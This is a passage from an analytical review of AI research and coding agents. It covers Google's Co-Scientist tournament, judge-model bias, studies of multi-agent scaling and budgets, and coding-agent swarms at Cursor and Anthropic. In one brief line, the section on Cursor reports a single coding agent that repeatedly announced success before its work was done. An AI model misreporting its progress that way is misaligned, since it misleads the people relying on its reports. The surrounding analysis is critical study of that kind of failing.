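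The bacterial case is the clearest test of the ranking because the top-ranked hypothesis was the one the researchers had confirmed. But it is a single case, and the researchers wrote the question knowing that it had an interesting answer.

None of the tests included a comparison group of low-ranked hypotheses, so the results show that experts can find active compounds on Co-Scientist's lists, but not that the tournament put the best hypotheses at the top. Oncologists choosing from 30 randomly selected candidates might also have found some that worked. The tests were also preliminary, as Gottweis and colleagues stress, because a drug that inhibits cells in a dish often fails in patients.

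KIRA6 was the only success among the drugs without earlier evidence, but the hypothesis behind it also partly failed. Co-Scientist's write-up explained at length why KIRA6 should work especially well in cells with the FLT3-ITD mutation, and named the cell line MOLM-13 as the target. The table shows how much KIRA6 it took to halve each cell line's viability.

| Cell line | Concentration needed (nanomolar) |
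|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control cells without leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia, with the mutation) | 1,750 |

KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against KG-1a as against the control cells, which Gottweis and colleagues present as promising. But MOLM-13 was the least sensitive of the five and took almost ten times as much of the drug to affect as the control cells did. The system had found an active compound, but its explanation pointed to the wrong cells. In its own review, the system had called the idea plausible and well reasoned and recommended testing it, while noting that the drug's selectivity needed experimental proof.

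### Persuasive hypotheses and true ones

A judge model that reads only the text of a hypothesis may reward a good explanation whether or not it is true. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make this objection to tournaments in general in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research. They argue that a tournament is one model grading another, however many matches and simulated reviews it includes, and can settle on ideas that persuade the judge. They regard Co-Scientist's laboratory tests as a rare case of evidence from outside the model.

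Gottweis and colleagues answer mainly by pointing to the link between ratings and accuracy on GPQA. They also designed the matches to reduce known weaknesses. With a simple prompt, the judge tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second, but the simulated debate nearly eliminated this bias. The debate was also better than the simple prompt at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when both had high ratings. Google DeepMind says that most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses, for example by checking claims against the scientific literature.

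These measures help most with random errors and with claims that someone can look up, and less with a judge's consistent preferences. Suppose the judge picks the better of two hypotheses 60% of the time and otherwise errs at random. Over many matches, the better one will settle about 70 Elo points ahead, the gap that corresponds to an expected score of 0.6. If the judge instead picks the more fluent hypothesis 60% of the time, that hypothesis will settle at the same lead, and extra matches would make the ranking more stable but no more accurate. The risk is greater in Co-Scientist because the same family of models writes the hypotheses, reviews them and judges the debates.

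*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of how well judge models match experts. The team invited scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to take part. For each paper, 26 language models received the research puzzle and its background, but not the authors' hypotheses, and proposed their own. Each participant rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. After removing careless responses, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

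Three judge models then rated hypotheses with the same instructions. Their scores correlated only weakly with the scientists', at 0.35 or less on every dimension. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, even when the prompt encouraged extreme scores. The models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI-written ones an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the scientists' 4.36. The scientists didn't rate their own hypotheses, so their ratings neither support this preference nor show that it is mistaken.

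A tournament avoids bunched scores because the judge has to pick a winner. When Bao and colleagues asked judge models to compare two hypotheses, the models agreed with the scientist's preference 53% to 61% of the time. The models' choices also shifted when the question was reworded without changing its meaning.

Those figures look poor, but experts often disagree with each other too. In a separate set of conference submissions, two independent reviewers preferred the same paper in 61% of comparisons. Better judges seem possible. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' preferences, and its biology version matched their choices in 69% of comparisons for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Such a judge would still reproduce a field's current preferences, including any mistaken ones.

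The study did not test Co-Scientist, whose web searches, repeated reviews and simulated debates might produce better judgments than a single prompt. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and they were giving opinions, since nobody had tested most of the ideas. Still, the results make it risky to treat a judge model's high rating as a substitute for an expert's opinion, and Gottweis and colleagues' narrow result with human experts supports the same caution.

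Bao and colleagues also found that every model predicted the absence of an expected effect even less often than human authors, who did so in only 0.8% of papers. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had made such a prediction, none of the models did. No judge could fix this gap, because it was in the proposals themselves.

Letting a scientist make the final choice may further narrow the range of hypotheses. The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and they cared more about how likely a hypothesis was to be true than how novel it was. If the judge in the ALS example is typical, the judge and the scientists both tend to favour safer ideas.

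### Who answers for the chosen hypothesis

The developers hold scientists responsible for how they use the system's hypotheses. Google DeepMind's announcement ends with a note that "users are responsible for any decisions they make using the outputs". Gottweis and colleagues describe continuous expert oversight, in which scientists always make the final decisions.

*Nature* takes a similar position. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on Co-Scientist and a second research system named Robin, reports that both teams want a scientist always in the loop. The journal published the two papers with an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". Since 2023, *Nature* has also refused to accept language models as authors, because an author must be accountable for the work. By that reasoning, the judge model can't be accountable for the choice of hypothesis,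 even if it helps cause it.

This arrangement is reasonable for deciding whether to run an experiment. In the leukaemia study, the oncologists who chose five drugs from a list of 30 were trained to assess them and could have rejected them all. The final review took about three hours, which is enough time for an expert to examine 30 written proposals, but not the far larger number of drugs that the system had already ranked lower.

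The developer has more control over that earlier selection. Google chose the judge model, wrote the instruction to pick a single winner, and decided that recombination should start from the top five. Google also decides what is too dangerous to propose, since the system rejects research goals it classifies as unsafe and excludes unsafe hypotheses from the tournament. If a flaw in these choices consistently causes good ideas to be ranked too low, a scientist who sees only the top of the list can hardly be responsible for it.

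Finding such a flaw would require the system's logs. Co-Scientist records all its activity and gives reasons for its recommendations, so someone with access could trace a rejected hypothesis back to the review or match that ruled it out. Outside researchers can study the design from the prompts and pseudocode, but they can't rerun a tournament exactly without the full source code. Google has withheld that code because of its ties to internal infrastructure, the computing power it needs and safety concerns.

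Neither the developer's note nor the journal's rules make anyone responsible for checking the hypotheses that lost. A laboratory could do part of this checking by including a few randomly chosen low-ranked hypotheses in each round of experiments. This would take some laboratory time, but it would provide the comparison group that the published tests lack.

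## The cost of coordination measured across 260 agent configurations

The tests of Co-Scientist compared whole systems, so they don't show how much its coordination helped or hurt. Kim and colleagues tried to measure this directly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the source of the earlier counts of model calls. They gave the same models, tools and prompts to single agents and to four kinds of team. The first version, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations of model, benchmark and design. A later version added two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

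### Five designs on six kinds of task

The nine models came from three families: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. In the main experiments, each model worked alone and in teams of its own copies:

- Single: one agent takes up to ten steps.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them or counting votes.
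- Centralised: an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds.
- Decentralised: three agents hold an all-to-all debate for three rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator, plus some messages between agents.

The tasks in all six benchmarks require several actions, unlike the exam questions in most debate experiments. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst team designs.

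| Task (benchmark) | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work (WorkBench) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
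| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The best teams on the financial benchmark gained 28 percentage points (from 34.9% to 63.1%), and the worst teams on the Minecraft benchmark lost 40 (from 56.8% to 17.0%). The average relative change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%.

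Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether a task divides into separate parts. In financial analysis, one agent can read regulatory news while a second reads company filings and a third studies operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent the recipe, another the inventory (which every agent could already see) and a third the crafting, so two of the three did nothing useful.

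This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading traces after the results were known. Kim and colleagues' task complexity score barely distinguishes financial analysis (0.407) from Minecraft (0.419). It also can't independently predict results, because one of its three components is how much teams lost on the task.

### Overhead and error amplification

Kim and colleagues measure overhead in turns, each an exchange in which an agent reasons and responds. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task and a centralised team averaged 27.7, an overhead of (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2, or 285%.

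| Design | Turns | Overhead | Success rate | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The three designs in which agents communicate came within 1.5 percentage points of the single agent's success rate, but they took about four to six times as many turns.

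The last column estimates, from the tokens in the traces, the extra work that errors caused as they spread. It is not a ratio of failure rates, since single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and independent teams could not have failed 17.2 times as often. Kim and colleagues define that ratio separately and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The success rates in the table imply 1.18 for independent teams and almost exactly 1 for the others.

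Central checking seemed to catch some errors. Agents left out information they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases at baseline, and in 8.3% under an orchestrator. The hybrid design introduced errors such as misread messages and conflicting assignments in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. In a smaller test with mixed teams on web research, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored two to five points higher than the reverse, so the workers' quality may matter more than the orchestrator's.

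The poor results of independent teams are weak evidence about independent agents in general. These teams had no selector and joined three reports without comparing them, which gave up the main advantage of having three. In many of the earlier experiments, a plain vote among separate answers matched or beat debate.

### How a team becomes too large

To describe how turns grow with the number of agents n, Kim and colleagues fitted this curve:

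turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For large teams, doubling the number of agents multiplies the turns by 2^1.724, or about 3.3. The added 0.5 makes this factor smaller for small teams, so going from two agents to four multiplies the turns by about 2.8. The curve predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

These predictions have a weak basis, because Kim and colleagues fitted the curve to averages for whole designs. The main experiments used teams of three, with or without an orchestrator. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns and three debating agents took 26.1, so the curve mixes the effect of adding agents with the effect of letting them talk.

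An example with invented numbers shows how such growth leads to a best team size. Suppose a job takes one agent 1 unit of time. A fifth of it has to happen in sequence, and the rest divides evenly among n agents. Each pair of agents also needs 0.01 units to keep its work consistent, and n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The total time is then

0.2 + 0.8/n + 0.01 × n(n − 1)/2

| Agents | Sequential work | Divided work | Coordination | Total time |
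|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 13 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 1.04 |

Adding one agent to a team of n saves 0.8/(n(n + 1)) in time but creates n new pairs, which add 0.01n. The fifth agent saves 0.04 and adds 0.04, so teams of four and five are equally fast. The sixth saves 0.027 and adds 0.05. A team of thirteen agents is slower than one agent alone.

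The first two terms are Amdahl's law, a computer engineering rule about dividing work among processors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fractions to show that four processors make such a job 2.5 times as fast and no number of processors can make it more than five times as fast. Under the law alone, adding processors brings diminishing returns but never a loss. The loss comes from the third term, which depends on the topology. If each agent coordinated only with a central hub, at 0.01 units per agent, the best size would be nine agents.

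Experiments also find an optimal team size, but it varies. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, those running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams running Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. These results fit poorly with their statement that a "hard resource ceiling" applies beyond three or four agents.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model take turns discussing exam questions. Larger teams produce longer conversations, so the researchers added neutral filler text to keep the length constant. With this control, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% on abstract algebra with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight. Each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the rise is six answers out of 51 and the fall is four. The result is consistent with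 an optimum near four agents, but the sample is far too small to establish one.

A different way of sharing information may remove much of the coordination cost. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish findings to a common datastore and are not assigned tasks. Its performance kept improving up to 128 agents running Qwen3.5-9B. The paper attributes the diminishing returns of other designs to agents reading an unlimited amount of one another's output. In the invented example, the third term would be much smaller for such a system.

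### What the regression explains

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from features such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and the overhead. In cross-validation, where they fitted the equation to some configurations and predicted the others, it explained 37.3% of the variance in success rates. The first version of the paper, which used four benchmarks, reported about 51%.

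Coordination measurements account for little of the 37.3% that the full equation explained. A shorter equation, with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0% with four parameters instead of 20. The full equation also has the highest AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters, of the four that Kim and colleagues compare. They write that this is the best score, but lower values of AIC are better.

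The direct coefficient for overhead is 0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.033 to 0.056, so it is indistinguishable from zero. This does not show that overhead is harmless. Kim and colleagues assigned each design one value for overhead, one for error amplification and so on, and used those values on every benchmark. Six such measures, including team size, therefore take only five combinations of values, one for each design. With so few combinations, a regression can show that designs differ, but it can't reliably separate the six effects to identify which property of a design is responsible.

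### What the 87% figure means

The equation identified the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for an equation based on model ability alone and 20% for random choice. This is evidence that the ranking of designs is fairly predictable within these six benchmarks.

The 87% figure is much weaker evidence about new kinds of task. Kim and colleagues held out individual configurations, so the equation had usually been fitted to other results from the same benchmark. A developer with those results could skip the equation and pick the design that did best on average on that benchmark, but the paper doesn't report how often that would work. In a January 2026 post for Google Research, Kim and colleagues described the figure as covering "87% of unseen tasks", which is broader than what they tested.

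In a small test of newer models on web research, the equation failed to pick the best design. It predicted that the hybrid design would score highest, at 56%, with each of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but the hybrid teams scored 39%, 44% and 40% respectively. The best design for each model was either centralised or decentralised, and scored 48% to 50%. The equation's predictions for those two designs were mostly close to the actual scores.

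### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold comes from a regression in which the effect of a larger team is 0.040 − 0.236 × b, where b is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

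Both coefficients are uncertain. The interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which on its own is consistent with a crossing anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second is significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.004), but not after correcting for the fact that the 260 results come from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues nevertheless call saturation their most robust finding. The coefficient that remains significant after the correction is the one for the single agent's success rate itself, which mainly shows that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better.

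The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 65% alone and 70% in a debate. This check used the best of the four team designs in each case, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. On Terminal-Bench, six of the eight models scored below 45% alone, so a developer following the rule would use a team. Choosing the centralised design for all six would have improved two scores, lowered two and left two unchanged.

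Chance can also produce a pattern like this. Suppose a single agent and a team would both solve 45% of tasks in the long run. With only twenty tasks, the single agent might score 35% through bad luck, and the team would then appear to gain ten points. If the single agent had good luck instead, the team would appear to lose. Low baselines therefore tend to coincide with gains even if coordination does nothing. In simulations from *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), a validation of this size got the direction right 60% of the time when the baseline had no real influence. It reached 15 of 16 in only 1% of those simulations, so this artefact alone probably doesn't explain the result.

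*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of comparisons between teams and single agents, gives a simple model in which a threshold does arise. In each round of discussion, wrong agents become right with probability c and right agents become wrong with probability a. If a share p of the agents is right at the start of a round, the round adds (1 − p)c to that share and removes pa. Accuracy therefore falls when p exceeds c/(a + c).

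On this account, there is no reason to expect the threshold to be 45% everywhere. The rates Bertalanič and Fortuna measured in their debates give thresholds of roughly 73% for Qwen2.5-7B on difficult arithmetic, 42% for Llama-3.1-8B and 13% for Ministral-3-8B. These estimates are rough because the model assumes constant rates and the measurements cover whole debates. In the published version, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

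### A test in customer service

Yang and Shi tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a centralised team, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third advised on company policy. They registered their plan in advance and capped each team's written output at four times a typical generous allowance for the single agent.

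The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic technical checks, and tied in the other. In the two combinations clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts a gain, the teams lost 13 and 22 percentage points. The rule was right in all ten combinations clearly above 45%, but a rule that always recommended a single agent would have been right in those too.

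The team was seriously handicapped because its orchestrator could not see the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only 25% of its instructions to change data. A fix raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with it. Changing the simulated customer also turned the one tie, in a combination close to the 45% threshold, into a ten-point gain for the team. The study is therefore evidence against applying the threshold automatically in a new setting, but it doesn't show that a better-designed team would lose.

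### How much depends on the budget

About three-quarters of the loss in Yang and Shi's main comparison came from conversations in which the team ran out of budget. When they removed the budget cap for the three combinations at or below 45%, one team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, another still lost by ten points, and the third remained roughly tied. The cap therefore explains part of the loss, but removing it did not give the teams a clear advantage over the single agent.

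Kim and colleagues did not vary the budget in this way. They report that all designs had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task. Divided by the turn counts in the overhead table, this is about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent, 170 for a centralised team and 110 for a hybrid team. If the budgets really were equal, teams may have lost on some tasks because each agent had too few tokens per turn to reason well. The loss would still matter to anyone with a fixed budget, but a larger budget might remove it.

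Other figures in the paper suggest that the budgets were not equal in every sense. Single and centralised systems succeeded about equally often, but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens. The centralised teams therefore probably used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps because several agents had to read the same material. A single agent could also take only ten steps, while three agents with three steps each per round could take 45 over five rounds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the budgets as only approximately matched, and Yang and Shi found no description of a token limit enforced during each task.

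If teams and single agents had equal computation, the results may understate what a team with more computation can do. If the teams had more computation and still only matched single agents on average, the accuracy figures understate how much coordination hurts performance. The large gains in financial analysis might then come from the extra computation, because a single agent with three times as many tokens might also have read more of the filings.

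Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine studies suggests that a team's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. Teams beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also produce several answers and combine them. Across the audited studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than these stronger baselines or single agents with a matched budget.

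The audit also gives a reason to expect this when every agent receives the same material. The agents' messages then contain no evidence that a single agent could not have found in that material, so discussion can help only by adding computation. The case for a team is stronger when its members hold different information, although they still have to share it and use it correctly. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, reaches a related conclusion for hierarchies of agents. Once a hierarchy is close to saturation, adding agents helps little, and further improvement requires messages that lose less information or agents whose errors overlap less.

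## Writing software with many agents at once

Companies that build software with agents can often raise the budget when a job turns out to be hard. Coordination problems then show up mainly as waiting, duplicated work and discarded code. Software engineers knew these problems from human teams long before language models. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, described them in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later.

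Brooks gives two reasons. First, newcomers have to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, and the effort of training them grows in proportion to their number. Second, if everyone's work has to fit with everyone else's, the effort of communication grows faster, because it depends on the number of pairs among n people, n(n − 1)/2. Three people form 3 pairs, 20 form 190, and 2,000 form almost 2 million. Brooks admitted that the law oversimplifies, and it matters much less for work that splits into independent tasks, such as cleaning hotel rooms.

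### Eight web applications and up to 32 agents

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) applied Brooks's idea to agents in an experiment from November 2026. Teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running a Kimi K2 model, built eight web applications, including an online shop and a birthday reminder. The agents had fixed roles, such as product manager, architect and engineer. As teams grew, tokens per agent first fell and then rose. They were lowest at about eight agents for seven of the applications and at six for the other. Wu and colleagues call this the optimal team size.

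However, total token use kept rising with team size, so a single agent used the fewest tokens. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose building an application takes 64 units of tokens regardless of team size, and coordinating n agents adds n² units.

| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 8 | 128 | 16 |
| 16 | 320 | 20 |
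| 32 | 1,088 | 34 |

A team of eight agents has the lowest cost per agent, but it costs nearly twice as much as one agent for the same application. The extra cost would be worthwhile only if the team worked faster or better, and the experiment's results don't include speed or quality by team size. The experiment also doesn't test Brooks's claim about late projects, because every team was complete from the start.

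Wu and colleagues then tried a design in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists, who rarely talk to each other. On five small applications, this team completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, the single-agent baseline. Both used about the same number of tokens. The gap is too small, and the applications too few, to show that the team was better.

### Locks and planners at Cursor

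Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, has run far larger teams of agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, describes how agents wrote a web browser from scratch, and his *Towards self-driving codebases* gives more detail. The first attempt used one agent, which lost track of its work and kept announcing success too early. Later single agents made good progress, Lin said in an interview (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*), but one agent would have taken too long to build a complete browser engine.

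Cursor's first team of agents had no hierarchy. Each agent looked in a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. An agent had to hold a lock on the file while changing it, to prevent clashes. Agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it or crashed while holding it, and some changed the file without it. Twenty agents did only about as much work as two or three.

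Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents made small, safe changes and none took on the hard problems. The project went on for long periods without progress. Any task without an owner, including a safety check, can be neglected in the same way.

Separating planners from workers solved most of this. Cursor went through two intermediate designs. In one, everything had to wait for the slowest worker. In the other, a single lead agent had so many duties that it sometimes stopped working or refused to delegate. The final design works as follows:

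1. A planner is responsible for the whole project. It writes no code, but divides the work into specific tasks.
2. If part of the project is large enough, the planner gives it to a sub-planner, which can divide it again.
3. A worker takes one task and completes it in its own copy of the code, without communicating with other workers.
4. The worker sends its planner a report with its results and any concerns, and the planner decides what to do next.

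Every part of the project now had an owner. Workers dealt only with a planner, so most of the pairwise communication Brooks described was no longer needed. About 2,000 agents were running at the peak. According to Lin, whom Willison quotes, most commits (saved sets of changes) caused no merge conflicts, which arise when two agents change the same lines of code in different ways.

Quality control also slowed the team down. Cursor had added an integrator agent to check and combine everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor chose to tolerate a small, steady rate of errors. Part of the team's speed therefore came from postponing work, because the code needs a final clean-up before release.

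The browser has more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive said it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). In the demonstration for Willison, it displayed Wikipedia and CNN usably but slowly, with JavaScript switched off because the agents had not finished that part.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Locks worked better in a project at Anthropic. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The February 2026 project had no orchestrator, and the agents did not message each other. An agent locked a task by adding a small text file named after it. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. The method probably worked because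 each task had its own lock, whereas Cursor's agents all competed for a single lock.

At first, the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was one giant task, and the agents got stuck. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

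Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to make the work divisible among the agents again. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files the agents' compiler had handled, and further tests could narrow it down. Each agent could then look for bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and these needed a separate search. The method depended on having a program that already did the job correctly, which developers of a new kind of software usually lack.

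The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 agent sessions, and cost just under $20,000. In each session, the agent started with no memory of earlier ones and spent considerable time getting oriented. This resembles the training time that Brooks described for new team members, except that the agents needed it again in every session.

The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of most test suites. It still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Opus 4.5, the previous model, had produced a working compiler that could not compile large projects, so the better model probably contributed to the result, along with the team of agents.

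### Rebuilding a database with a better design

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports a July 2026 comparison of Cursor's browser-era system with a redesigned one. Both had to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, using the same models and time limit. After four hours, the new system answered 73% to 85% of the queries in a hidden test suite correctly, depending on the models. The old system's runs ranged from 11% to 77%.

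The difference in coordination was largest with the model Grok 4.5, where Cursor stopped the old system after about two hours.

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Major components in the code | 54 | 9 |

The old system made 68,000 commits in that time, about 70 times the new system's pace, but much of this work undid or repeated what other agents had done. It had three separate packages for the same database language. In the new system, planners record design decisions in shared documents and make sure no two of them decide the same question. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, and another splits up files that have grown too large.

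The comparison used the same models and time limits, so it is good evidence that how agents coordinate matters a great deal. It can't show which change helped most, because Lin made many changes at once. Cursor also picked a task on which the old system was known to struggle.

The cost depended mainly on which model did the routine work. A run with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. A run with Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers.

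None of these projects shows what one agent could have done with the same money. Lin mentions extra runs with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", but this seems to mean one model in every role, and Cursor graded those runs only informally. Cursor and Anthropic also sell the tools they describe and chose which projects to publish. Their accounts are most informative about failures, because the companies had little commercial reason to invent them. The accounts establish that large teams of agents can produce working software, but not that a team is the best way to produce it.

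### Only one agent writes

Cognition, which sells a coding agent named Devin, at first advised against such teams. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of two agents building a copy of Flappy Bird, where one makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Showing both agents the full instructions and history helps, but they can still choose different visual styles. Every action involves small decisions that nobody wrote down, and agents working at the same time can't see the ones the others make. Yan therefore recommended a single agent that works through the task in order, with a second model to summarise its history if it grows too long.

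Ten months later, Yan (2026) relaxed this advice in *Multi-Agents*, arguing that several agents can now usefully contribute to a task as long as only one of them writes. For example, a review agent finds an average of two bugs per set of changes that Devin submits, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The reviewer works best when it has not seen the coding agent's context, even if both use the same model. This is a practical reason to limit what agents read, although Yan gives no figures for reviewers that share the context.

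Cognition also uses a manager agent that divides large tasks among child agents. This stretches the single-writer rule and closely resembles Cursor's planners and workers. Yan still considers loose networks of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". The post also points out that the browser and compiler projects had a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

### Giving the same work to one agent

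Anthropic's June 2025 account of its Research feature does include a single-agent comparison. A team of Claude Sonnet 4 search agents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. But Anthropic found that single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a public test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Much of the team's lead may therefore come from its larger budget, as the matched-budget results above suggest. Anthropic considered most coding tasks less suitable for teams than research because coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel.

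Academic tests of pairs of coding agents support this caution. In each of the 652 tasks in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each had to add one feature to the same software. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features. Letting the agents message each other reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do.

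In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall may be unrelated to coordination. If each extra agent also added a feature to build, and features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would still fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

A November 2026 test, reported in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), used a newer model and also let agents take turns. Pairs of agents received requests from two imaginary developers. Some requests required incompatible changes to the same code, unless an agent found a design that satisfied both. Others required two pieces of code that had to work together. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

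| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Connected requests | Token cost (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.4 |

The pairs scored lower than the single agent despite using more tokens, so a smaller token budget can't explain the gap. Weak coding doesn't explain most of it either, because when agents could check their work against the actual tests, one agent satisfied both clashing requests 98% of the time, while two agents working at once did so 38% of the time. Six combinations of coding tools and open-weight models showed the same pattern, with average success on clashing requests falling from 60% for one agent to 19% for two working at once.

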